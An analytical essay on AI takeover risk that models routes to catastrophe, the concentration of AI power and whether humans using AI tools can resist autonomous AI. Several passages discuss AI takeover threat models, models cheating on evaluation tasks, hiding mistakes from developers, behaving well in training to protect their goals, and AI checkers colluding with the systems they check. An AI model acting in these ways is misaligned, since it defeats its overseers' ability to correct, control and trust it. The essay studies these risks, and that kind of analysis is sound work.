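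The poor record matters more for timing, on which several sceptics relied. James said his view of the risk would be substantially different for the twenty-second century. Blake's estimate for 2100 was between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent, but Blake also mentioned a forecast of 4 per cent for extinction by 2200 on another platform, which may include causes other than AI. If progress is running several decades ahead of what these sceptics expected, some of the risk they assigned to the next century belongs in this one, and by their own reasoning their estimates for 2100 should be noticeably higher.

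Some people who were already concerned have become more concerned. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He didn't give a number there, and a takeover need not kill anyone. The 2023 study had asked participants how their estimates would change if at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano, said by 2030 that their probability of catastrophe had halved. The median concerned participant would have dropped to 6 per cent, while the median sceptic would not have moved. Gus, one of the sceptics, explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so a change in their opinion would mean little to him unless he knew the reason for it. Warnings from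 the same people probably also carry little weight with the sceptics. If the median superforecaster came to put the risk at 5 per cent or more, however, the median sceptic would go up to 1 per cent.

People also differ about which risks count as low. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, calls a risk of about 10 per cent over 50 years low. That is at least ten times the limit used here for a low estimate, and about 80 times the sceptics' median. Two people who both call the risk low may therefore disagree more than Barnett and the median concerned participant do.

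### A model with three routes to catastrophe

Teshi, one of the concerned participants, thought the two groups multiplied the probabilities of different events. Sceptics multiply the probabilities of all the things that must happen for humanity to die out, and get a low probability of extinction. Concerned people do the same for survival, and get a low probability that humanity survives. A simple model can show when each calculation is appropriate.

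Suppose that there are three routes to an existential catastrophe, this time including permanent loss of control. The first is takeover, whose probability is T. For a takeover to happen, somebody must first gain overwhelming power. Either one side comes to dominate all the others (probability a), or AI systems combine against humans (probability b). Humans with their AI tools must then fail to resist (c), and the stronger party must decline to keep its bargains with the weaker one (d). If these are independent,

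T = [1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)] × c × d.

The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of a and b happens. The second route is erosion, E, in which competition gradually and permanently removes humans from control without any seizure of power. The third is destruction, D, in which some person, group or accident destroys civilisation. Humanity has to avoid all three, so the total probability of catastrophe is

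P = 1 − (1 − T)(1 − E)(1 − D).

Each of the six inputs corresponds to the failure of one premise. The table gives two sets of inputs, neither of them anyone's published view, chosen so that the totals match the two medians from the 2023 study. Only the numbers match, because the study did not count a peaceful loss of control.

| Input | Premise that fails | Higher set | Lower set |
|---|---|---|---|
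| a: one side dominates | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| b: AI systems combine | 3 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| c: humans with tools fail to resist | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| d: the strong don't keep bargains | 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| E: erosion | 5 | 0.1 | 0.0003 |
| D: destruction | 6 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| **T: takeover** | | **9%** | **0.08%** |
| **P: total** | | **about 20%** | **about 0.12%** |

In the higher set, the chance that someone gains overwhelming power is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36 per cent. Multiplying this by 0.5 twice gives a T of 9 per cent. The total is then 1 − 0.91 × 0.9 × 0.98, or 19.7 per cent. In the lower set, only E and D look extreme. The chance that someone gains overwhelming power is about 4 per cent, and multiplying this by 0.1 and 0.2 gives a T of 0.08 per cent.

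Mutual checks among AI systems can lower only T, the chance of takeover. If someone who holds the higher set of estimates became certain that no takeover would ever succeed, their total would fall from 19.7 per cent to 11.8 per cent, which is still far from low. To get below 1 per cent, they would also have to put the combined chance of erosion and destruction below 1 per cent, and to reach 0.12 per cent they would have to be nearly certain that neither will happen. AI systems that guard against each other might also catch a terrorist who was making a virus, but that is a separate claim about D, the chance of destruction, and it does not follow from the systems being well matched. In the 2023 study, the sceptics wrote a good deal that would support a very small D, but very little that would support a very small E, the chance of erosion.

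The low total also depends on treating the failures as independent. One reason for a powerful system to keep its bargains with humans is that they could make trouble if it broke them, but that reason disappears if humans have already lost the ability to resist. If d therefore fails whenever c does, the lower total rises from 0.12 per cent to about 0.44 per cent, nearly four times as much, while the higher total rises only from 19.7 to 27.7 per cent. If c also failed whenever a or b did, because a force that had overcome every other AI system could certainly overcome humans with weaker tools, the lower total would reach 4 per cent. Failures can also be linked in the other direction. A failed attempt by a few AI systems to combine might frighten governments into building much better defences, which would make c less likely to fail when it mattered. This is roughly what the sceptics meant when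 they said that society would respond to warnings. A low estimate is much more sensitive to these links than a high one, because it is low mainly as a result of multiplying probabilities together.

A low estimate is also sensitive to doubt about the model itself. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that the lower set is right, and gives the remaining 5 per cent to the higher set, would have an overall estimate of 1.1 per cent, about nine times the original figure. To stay at or below 0.2 per cent, they could give the higher set at most about a 1 in 240 chance of being right. The same doubt changes a high estimate much less. Someone who holds the higher set and gives the lower one a 5 per cent chance only goes from 19.7 to 18.8 per cent.

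Blake had put the chance of extinction at about one in a thousand. In a recorded call with Wesley, a concerned participant, Blake agreed that current safeguards didn't look sufficient and did not know whether people would invent better ones in time. Wesley couldn't see how to get that number from those beliefs. The moderator suggested that Blake was reserving most of the probability for outcomes nobody had thought of, and Blake said this might be fair. Wesley then asked why humans should turn out fine in nearly all of those outcomes.

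Blake had partly answered this earlier in the call. Humans differ in their politics, bodies and reactions to threats, which makes it hard for any one process to kill them all within a lifetime. This diversity is a good reason to expect survivors even if events take an unexpected turn, but a much weaker reason to expect that the survivors would still be in control.

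## Whether power will stay spread among many AI systems

Barnett begins his case for premise 1 with the unequal distribution of wealth among individuals, power among nations and revenue among companies. Each roughly follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few holders have far more than everyone else, but one holder rarely has more than about 80 per cent of the total. So before looking at anything specific to AI, he thinks we should consider it unlikely that one AI agent, or one united group of them, could easily take over the world. He expects critics to call these comparisons weak evidence. He also grants that revolutions happen and are a reasonable comparison too, which is partly why his estimate is 10 per cent and not much lower.

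### How well the comparisons fit

A Pareto distribution doesn't rule out a dominant holder. Suppose there are five AI developers, and the second has half as much power as the first, the third has a third as much, and so on. The first then has 44 per cent of the total. If the second has an eighth as much as the first, the third a twenty-seventh, and so on, the first has 84 per cent. Both distributions follow the Pareto pattern and differ only in steepness. We can't infer from figures about personal wealth how steep the distribution of AI power will be.

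How spread out we should expect power to be also depends on what we compare AI systems to. Revenue is spread out across the whole economy but much less so within a single market, such as web search, where Google handles roughly nine in ten searches. Armed force is even more concentrated, since in most countries the government has nearly all of it. We should expect a handful of dominant AI systems if they are like nations, but only one if they are like armed factions within one territory.

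A large share is also different from a decisive strategic advantage. The Spanish conquerors won without a large share, and the American monopoly on atomic bombs didn't lead to world rule.

Unlike AI systems, people, companies and countries can't copy themselves. A bank can't turn its best trader into ten thousand traders, and a firm that doubles its staff has to find, train and manage the new people. An AI developer can run another copy of its best model as soon as it has the chips, although a very large AI workforce may have management problems of its own.

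They also rarely improve their own successors. If two fortunes both grow by 5 per cent a year, the ratio between them stays the same. But if the dominance doctrine is right about automated research, the leading AI developer also improves faster than its rivals, so the ratio increases. Amadori and colleagues quote Anthropic's prediction, in a pitch to investors, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". So far, this hasn't happened among publicly available models.

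Market shares can shift quickly even without AI self-improvement. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found in spring 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. If two companies started with equal revenue and one grew tenfold a year while the other grew 3.5-fold, the faster one would have 74 per cent of their combined revenue after one year and 89 per cent after two. Growth that fast seldom lasts, but less than two years of it would take the faster company past Barnett's 80 per cent.

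Barnett's main reply to such worries is that change will be incremental. He expects AI systems to get better at coordinating gradually, so people could predict any concentration of power and pull back before it went too far. He also largely accepts the arguments of Hanson, Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace against a sudden takeoff. But incremental change can still be fast. A capability that doubles every month grows smoothly, yet increases about four thousandfold in a year.

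### From a lead in time to a gap in power

People usually describe a lead in AI as a number of months, meaning how long the second developer will take to reach the point where the first is now. If capability doubles every D months, a lead of L months makes the leader more capable by a factor of

2^(L/D).

The table gives this factor for several leads and speeds.

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
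|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 | 64 |

So a six-month lead matters very little when progress is slow but may be overwhelming when it is fast. The formula doesn't include the number of firms, so adding ten companies a year behind the leader wouldn't change the gap. More competitors do make a close second more likely, but if progress is fast enough, even a company that is only slightly behind in time will be far behind in capability.

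Capability has no natural unit, so any such factor depends on what one measures. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the time a person would need for the tasks that a model can complete in half of its attempts. It compares closed models, which run only on their developers' terms, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. In September 2026 the open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind. Task length for closed models was doubling every 5.5 months, so the gap was a factor of 1.74. If a closed model could do twelve-hour tasks, the best open-weight model could do tasks of about seven hours, and it is hard to see how that difference alone would let anyone take over the world. With a factor of 64, if the weaker system could do a day's work, the stronger could do about three months' work.

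Mozilla also found that task length was doubling faster for open-weight models, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, the open models would catch up in about eleven months. I don't expect this to happen so neatly, because it is easier to follow a leader than to overtake one.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model how a lead could turn into a takeover. In their model the leading system needs a certain time to plan and carry out an attack, and the second system needs a certain time to prepare a defence but starts later. A single winner emerges when

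attack time < lag + defence time.

The defender therefore has to be quicker than the attacker just to make up for its late start. In one illustration, the lag is probably months while attacks and defences take days, which gives at least a 92 per cent chance of a single winner. That number follows from the assumed inputs and isn't a forecast. The basic model also includes only two systems, assumes that the leader attacks as soon as it can, and leaves out any possibility of a bargain.

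If both systems take equally long to develop, the development time cancels out, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that it doesn't affect how many survive. Faster progress can still matter by making attacks and defences quicker. Suppose the second system is three months behind, an attack takes twelve months and a defence takes three. The defence is ready after six months, in time to stop the attack. If AI makes both jobs ten times faster but the lag stays the same, the attack takes 1.2 months and the defence is ready after 3.3, too late to stop it.

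Attacks that need factories are harder to speed up. Amadori and colleagues quote the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects that a lead in AI would be decisive even against nuclear weapons. He expects that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. But someone would have to build those factories first, and rivals would probably notice. A cyberattack that disabled a country's ability to retaliate would need much less construction. So nuclear-armed states can probably hold out against a rival with a modest AI lead, unless that rival can break into their launch systems.

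### How close the public models are

In autumn 2026 the best public models were nearly level. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the research group Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, and that Google was closer to the front than at any time since February (*The Epoch Brief*). In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within days, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) puts these two models at the top of the index. A separate ranking by Artificial Analysis also put them first and second, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

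Different companies also lead in different fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that the model set a record in mathematics when it came out but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering. This makes it harder for one company to dominate every field, although a lead in software engineering may matter more because it helps build the next model.

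Open-weight models have stayed within a few months of the leading closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days after the first public closed model to match its score each major open-weight model was released. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it was released in November 2026. By 3 December that lag had grown to 93 days, because it increases daily between releases. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

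These lags show no clear sign of having lengthened over two and a half years, as they should have if small leads reliably turned into large ones. This is the best evidence for premise 1. But if progress has sped up, the same lag in days now means a larger gap in capability. The lag also varies by field. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a longer lag in computer security, where a quick attack would be most likely.

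Near-ties between models may also partly reflect the limits of the tests. Two models that both solve nearly every problem on a test will look equal even if one is much better. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were becoming harder to measure in public models.

### What the laboratories keep to themselves

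These comparisons cover only models that companies have released. In the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. According to the article, an Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

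A company has commercial reasons to release a model about as good as its rivals', but it may hold back anything better because of safety, cost or secrecy. Public scores can therefore stay close while the gap between internal models grows. Suppose two companies' public models are tied, but one company's best internal model is nine months ahead of its public one and the other's is two months ahead. The first company has a seven-month lead that public rankings don't show. If capability doubles every two months, its best internal model is about 11 times as capable as the other company's.

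The developers' internal models could also be about equally capable. Mills describes surprising breakthroughs at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is some evidence that at least two developers are near the frontier. It is much weaker evidence about Google, the Chinese developers or anyone else.

The best outside look at one of these companies is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The team was confident that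 faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that doubling overall progress requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Progress comes from better methods and more training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so if labour and compute matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of this, or four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra's rough estimate for the present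 is therefore tenfold, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

Whether this threatens premise 1 depends on when rivals get the same help. Suppose two developers each double their capability every six months, and one is six months ahead, which makes it twice as capable. If AI tools cut the doubling time to three months for both at once, the gap stays at a factor of 2 and the lag falls to three months. But if the follower speeds up only when it reaches the level where the leader sped up, the lag stays at six months and the gap grows to a factor of 4. The first case is more likely when companies sell their best models and rivals can use them for research, and the second when companies use those models only internally. Holding back a dangerous model could therefore widen the leader's advantage, even if it also makes the model's use safer in some ways.

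Secrecy also helps leading developers pull away from the rest. Hanson expected leaks to keep this from happening, but Anthropic, a leading developer, tried to prevent them. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said it aimed to remove information that could accelerate other developers.

The redactions also matter for Barnett's hope that people would notice power concentrating. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned this in November. A delay of nearly four months is unimportant if capability doubles every year, but if it doubles every month, capability would grow more than tenfold before anyone outside could react.

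### Who has the computing power

If two owners have equally good models, the one who can run ten times as many copies has more power. Power is therefore more concentrated when measured by computing capacity than by the rankings. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The American share is not far below the 80 per cent that Barnett considers rare. Several companies share it, but they are all subject to one government, which could in principle take control of their systems.

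Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI will come to control most of the world's usable AI computing power by 2028, according to *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, a chart from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. He expects the two companies to account for half of new capacity by the end of 2027, and new chips to do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so half of the new chips could outperform all the old ones.

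This is one analyst's forecast, but shares can change that fast. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70 per cent of the capacity at the end of any year is less than a year old. A company that started with nothing and bought half of all new capacity would have 35 per cent of the total after one year and 45 per cent after two. A newcomer could break up a concentration of capacity in the same way, though few could afford to buy that much.

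The owners are also less separate than they appear. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, points out that large technology companies hold big stakes in AI laboratories that compete with their own AI work. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. The companies remain separate because these stakes don't give the investors control, but some of the richest potential rivals now have a reason to accept it if the leader pulls ahead.

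### Which kind of plurality the premise needs

The phrase "many AI systems" can refer to many models, many copies of one model, many owners or many independent goals. A company with fifty different models is still one owner. A million copies of one model add to the power of whoever directs them. If nobody directs them, the outcome depends partly on whether the copies act together. A thousand businesses that rent the same model depend on one supplier, which can change or withdraw the model for all of them at once.

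If AI systems do what their owners want, premise 1 requires several owners with comparable power, but the models don't have to differ. Five countries with identical models and similar numbers of chips could restrain each other. Theft could even help preserve this balance, because a rival that stole the leader's model would catch up overnight.

If AI systems don't do what their owners want, having many owners offers little protection. The premise then holds only if systems of comparable power have goals that differ for independent reasons. Similar training could make their goals alike, which was also the weak point in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's case for a multipolar world. Barnett expects separate training runs and later adjustments to make AI systems diverse. They probably will differ in many respects, such as style and skill, but they could still share the one goal that matters for whether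 power stays spread.

Nobody knows in advance which of these situations will arise, so a low estimate that relies on premise 1 requires both several owners and several independent goals. As of late 2026, there is better evidence for several owners than for several independent goals. But only developers with comparable internal models and enough chips to run them count, and there may be as few as two or three. A merger or a government takeover could then leave only one.

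## Whether humans using AI tools can hold their own against autonomous AI systems

Even if power stays spread among several developers and their systems, humans could lose control if an AI system acting on its own account could outmanoeuvre any government or company that people run. Premise 2 is that it could not. Drexler made an early case for this premise, and the computer scientists Barak and Edelman made a more detailed one in 2022. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, they argue that the contest that matters is between an autonomous AI with long-term goals and humans equipped with AI systems that do short tasks. People usually imagine AI competing against unaided humans, as in chess, but Barak and Edelman expect humans to use AI too.

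### Short tasks and long plans

In this argument, a goal is short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits once the work is done. Examples are designing a bridge, writing a program to a specification, and choosing shares that will do well next week. Raising a company's value over ten years and taking over the world are long-term goals, because nobody can confidently assess a strategy for either until someone has carried it out. A system that acts in the world can still have short-term goals, as a self-driving car does.

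Barak and Edelman say that humans would lose control only if two hypotheses are true. The first is that a powerful AI with long-term goals will exist, which they accept for the sake of argument. The second is that in several key fields only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful, so a country that used only AIs with short-term goals would fall far behind. They doubt the second hypothesis, and if it is false, humans using AIs with short-term goals could match an autonomous AI with long-term goals.

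Their main reason is that forecasts get less accurate further into the future. Elaborate weather models beat simple rules over days or weeks, but further ahead they do no better than a seasonal average. Companies and countries are also hard to forecast, because they contain many unpredictable people and small surprises grow into large ones. Extra intelligence therefore hardly improves a plan past some horizon. An AI could be a far better engineer than any human but only slightly better at strategy.

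They also argue from how developers train AI. Suppose a system gets a reward only after H steps, and each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end. The chance of ever reaching the reward is

(1 − p)^H.

If each step has an independent 1 per cent chance of failure, the chance of completing 100 steps without one is 37 per cent, but for 1,000 steps it is only 0.004 per cent. Developers therefore have good reason to train on short objectives, and Barak and Edelman see no reason why such training should reliably produce one particular long-term goal. For example, the language models of 2022 could have raised their total score by repeating a meaningless word, because after about ten repetitions the next one is easy to predict. They didn't, because training had scored them on one word at a time.

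Two further claims support the idea that people could direct most of AI's power. First, people may be able to extract useful short-term components from a long-term system. Second, checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. For example, quantum mechanics took thousands of years and several scientific revolutions to discover, but undergraduates can learn it.

### The chief executive and the adviser

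Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. An AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and explains its proposal in terms of something people can measure, such as selling at a loss to gain market share. AI runs the other firm entirely, and its AI chief executive may choose a strategy that has no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that can be justified only by working through an enormous number of moves and replies. The strategy works only if the firm sticks to it, so the owners have to trust the AI blindly.

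They think that strategies like this would seldom work outside games, because unforeseen events would disrupt them, and that sensible boards would reject them anyway. An AI chief executive might instead have superhuman intuition for good decisions. They couldn't rule this out, but in 2022 they saw no evidence for it.

For evidence about humans they turned to Swedish army entrance tests, using figures from Dal Bó and colleagues for men in various occupations.

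| Occupation | Average test score | Standard deviations above average | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Heads of firms with 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
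| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Heads of firms with 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if quick information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scores on cognitive tests. But doctors score higher than the heads of large firms, who earn three times as much.

This test could not have shown such a result, because its scale runs from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of two points, so even a group of geniuses could average at most two standard deviations above the mean. The leaders' averages are still well below 9, so the data show that most leaders are not at the very top. But among chief executives, the score rises with the size of the firm, as we would expect if intelligence helped. Leaders also need ambition, connections and luck, and selecting people for several things at once lowers their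 average on each one, even if more of each is always better.

The larger problem is that the table compares humans only with other humans. The difference between a mayor and a doctor is tiny compared with the difference between either of them and a system that could read every document in a company overnight. We can't infer from the data what happens that far outside the human range. Barak and Edelman could still defend their main claim without the Swedish data, since AI advisers might supply whatever intelligence a human chief executive lacked.

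### Winning without better foresight

An autonomous AI might benefit from a chaotic world just by reacting faster than a person, even if it could not see further ahead.

The unpredictability that makes deep strategy useless also makes slow decisions a greater disadvantage. Suppose two rivals make equally good plans, and events are so unpredictable that any plan loses half its value each month. A rival that makes a new plan every day keeps on average 99 per cent of a fresh plan's value, while one that makes a new plan every three months keeps 42 per cent. If plans take a year to lose half their value, the slower rival keeps 92 per cent, and speed matters much less.

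The number of AI systems could matter as much as their speed. Barak and Edelman point out that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he could build on more of other people's work, not because he was cleverer, and that since the invention of language no individual's intelligence has limited what humanity can do. But this is also a reason to worry about AI, because a million copies of one system that shared everything they learned could have the same collective advantage over a government that humanity has over a single person.

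Critics of the essay have added that an AI could take over through short steps, such as breaking into computers, copying itself and earning money. These are the kind of tasks that Barak and Edelman expect AI to do well. Money and computing power are useful in almost any future, so an AI could gather them without predicting what will happen.

The best reply is that humans can follow the same simple rule, and they start with nearly all the money, computers and weapons. They can also prepare their defences in advance. Barak and Edelman suggest using AI to write much more software with a mathematical proof of its security. An attacker can't find a flaw in what the proof covers, however fast it searches, but it might find one elsewhere or persuade someone with access to let it in. Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much with persuasion, since clever adults often fail to get a bone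 from a dog or a toy from a child. That conclusion seems hasty, since an adult is much better at getting the bone than another dog would be, partly because the adult can offer something in exchange.

Human deliberation may still be too slow for some decisions, even with good advisers. A government could decide in advance how its automated defences should respond. They would then act as fast as the attacker, but the government's control over them would depend on how well it had foreseen the attack.

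### When checking becomes the bottleneck

The humans in this argument direct short-term AI by checking its output. If a task takes a person five hours to do and half an hour to check, AI help lets that person complete at most ten times as much work as before, no matter how fast the AI is or how many agents they use. An autonomous AI that trusted its own copies would not have this limit.

Some work is also harder to check. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, but a program can pass all its tests and still fail months later, and nobody has a list of correct answers to compare foreign policy advice against.

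METR has had trouble checking results even on tasks that a computer can score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that about 1,000 test runs of a model should in theory take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because of software failures and partly because several people have to review any runs in which the model may have cheated. In June 2026 METR could not give a robust result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the model could do tasks of about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left out the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

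People can save time by checking a random sample of an AI's work. If they check 50 pieces out of 1,000 and the AI has cheated on 100, they will almost certainly find a case. If it has cheated on only one, they have a 5 per cent chance of finding it. Sampling is therefore good at catching frequent cheating but likely to miss a single, carefully chosen case. People can also have AI systems check each other, which works only if the checkers don't side with the systems they are checking.

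How developers respond to the cheating they discover also matters. Suppose they learn after six weeks that a system has hidden its mistakes, and they train it on those cases. It might learn to stop hiding mistakes, or it might learn to hide them for longer than six weeks. In the second case, the developers have rewarded it for planning further ahead. A system that already had a long-term goal would also have a reason to behave well in training, so that the developers wouldn't change the goal. Barak and Edelman recognise that short-term training might produce long-term goals by accident, but they expect avoiding this to be easier than giving the right goals to a system meant to care about the distant future. Their argument can also hold if some tools are unsafe, as long as humans have enough trustworthy tools that are about as good as the untrustworthy ones and can tell which is which.

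### Whether the human still adds anything

Chess is a reason to doubt that the firm with the human chief executive could stay competitive. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a computer consistently beat computers playing alone. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess and Go program, presumably because the human would now be superfluous.

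In business or politics, a human might remain useful for longer. People may prefer to deal with someone they can understand and hold responsible, and a firm they trust can make deals that an AI-run firm can't. But if the human adds neither judgement nor trust, a rival can gain by operating without one, and competition creates pressure to do so whether or not any AI wants power. Premise 2 therefore depends on how long people keep some advantage over the AI systems that advise them.

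### How long a task AI can finish

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which Mozilla also used to compare open and closed models. It measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a person. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would.

The horizon has grown faster than expected. In January 2026 the best measured model could do tasks that take a person about five hours, and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a newer model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called her forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few long tasks. In November Kinniment and colleagues published an update with longer tasks. Faisal (2026), citing The Information,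 reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Cotra had given only a one in five chance that the horizon would exceed 40 hours, which is about a working week.

The models did worse on the tasks in the update that require judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports.

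The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A horizon estimated at 40 hours could therefore be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

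AI agents look less capable in companies' own work than on METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. In a November follow-up under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October agents completed without help 46 per cent of the two- to four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23 per cent in March. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Staff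 choose which tasks to hand over, so these rates may not apply to all of their work.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks have misled forecasters. He finds that, at a success rate of 80 per cent, extrapolations from METR's chart give time horizons 33 times as long as those for real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. His comparison is a good reason not to read a one-week horizon as the ability to replace an employee for a week. It is weaker evidence about the future, since OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months.

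These results fit Barak and Edelman's prediction that AI would be strongest where people can check the work. Other parts of their case are now weaker. They wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, had seen little success outside games and other simple settings. It has since driven much of the progress in mathematics and coding, where computers can check the answers. Developers can now reward a system for completing a long piece of work, so training is less limited than it seemed in 2022.

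If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from a working week to ten years of work in under three years. A good reason to doubt this is that Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Making a ten-year strategy is also different from doing ten years of work. A chief executive may settle on a strategy after a few weeks of thought, and today's models can already do weeks of some kinds of work. But they lack feedback, because it takes ten years to find out whether a ten-year strategy was good. Humans have the same problem, so AI might not need to become very good at strategy to catch up with them.

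For now, people can contribute better judgement than AI systems have, which supports premise 2. But none of these measurements compares a human using AI with an AI working alone. A direct test would be to have both run similar businesses for a year or two, with the same tools and starting money, and check whether the human's judgement made up for the delay the human added.

### Barak's view in 2026

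In July 2026 Barak returned to the subject without Edelman in *All Watched Over* (Barak, 2026). He expects AI systems to become far more intelligent than people, and now worries that the "default path" could be concentration of power in the hands of a few organisations or of the AI itself.

The essay takes its title from a 1967 Richard Brautigan poem about "machines of loving grace", a phrase that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, later used as the title of an essay. Amodei suggested, with much uncertainty, that AI systems might one day decide how to distribute resources to people. Barak thinks this looks close to a benevolent dictatorship. He prefers the vision of Californian hobbyists in the 1970s, who hoped small, cheap computers would take power away from the owners of large ones. But AI has so far moved towards larger and more expensive data centres.

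Barak still thinks that greater intelligence neither entitles a system to rule nor makes its rule inevitable. In 2022 he and Edelman noted that societies don't choose their cleverest members as leaders. In 2026 he writes that people, institutions and legislators can decide how to trade efficiency and safety against individual freedom. He wants no party, not even an AI with good values, to have a monopoly on intelligence, and he compares this to the checks and balances of the American constitution. He rejects the argument that AI is so dangerous that only a government or a careful laboratory should control it. He says that some of the threats governments have used to restrict freedom were real, but that the restrictions were not worth it.

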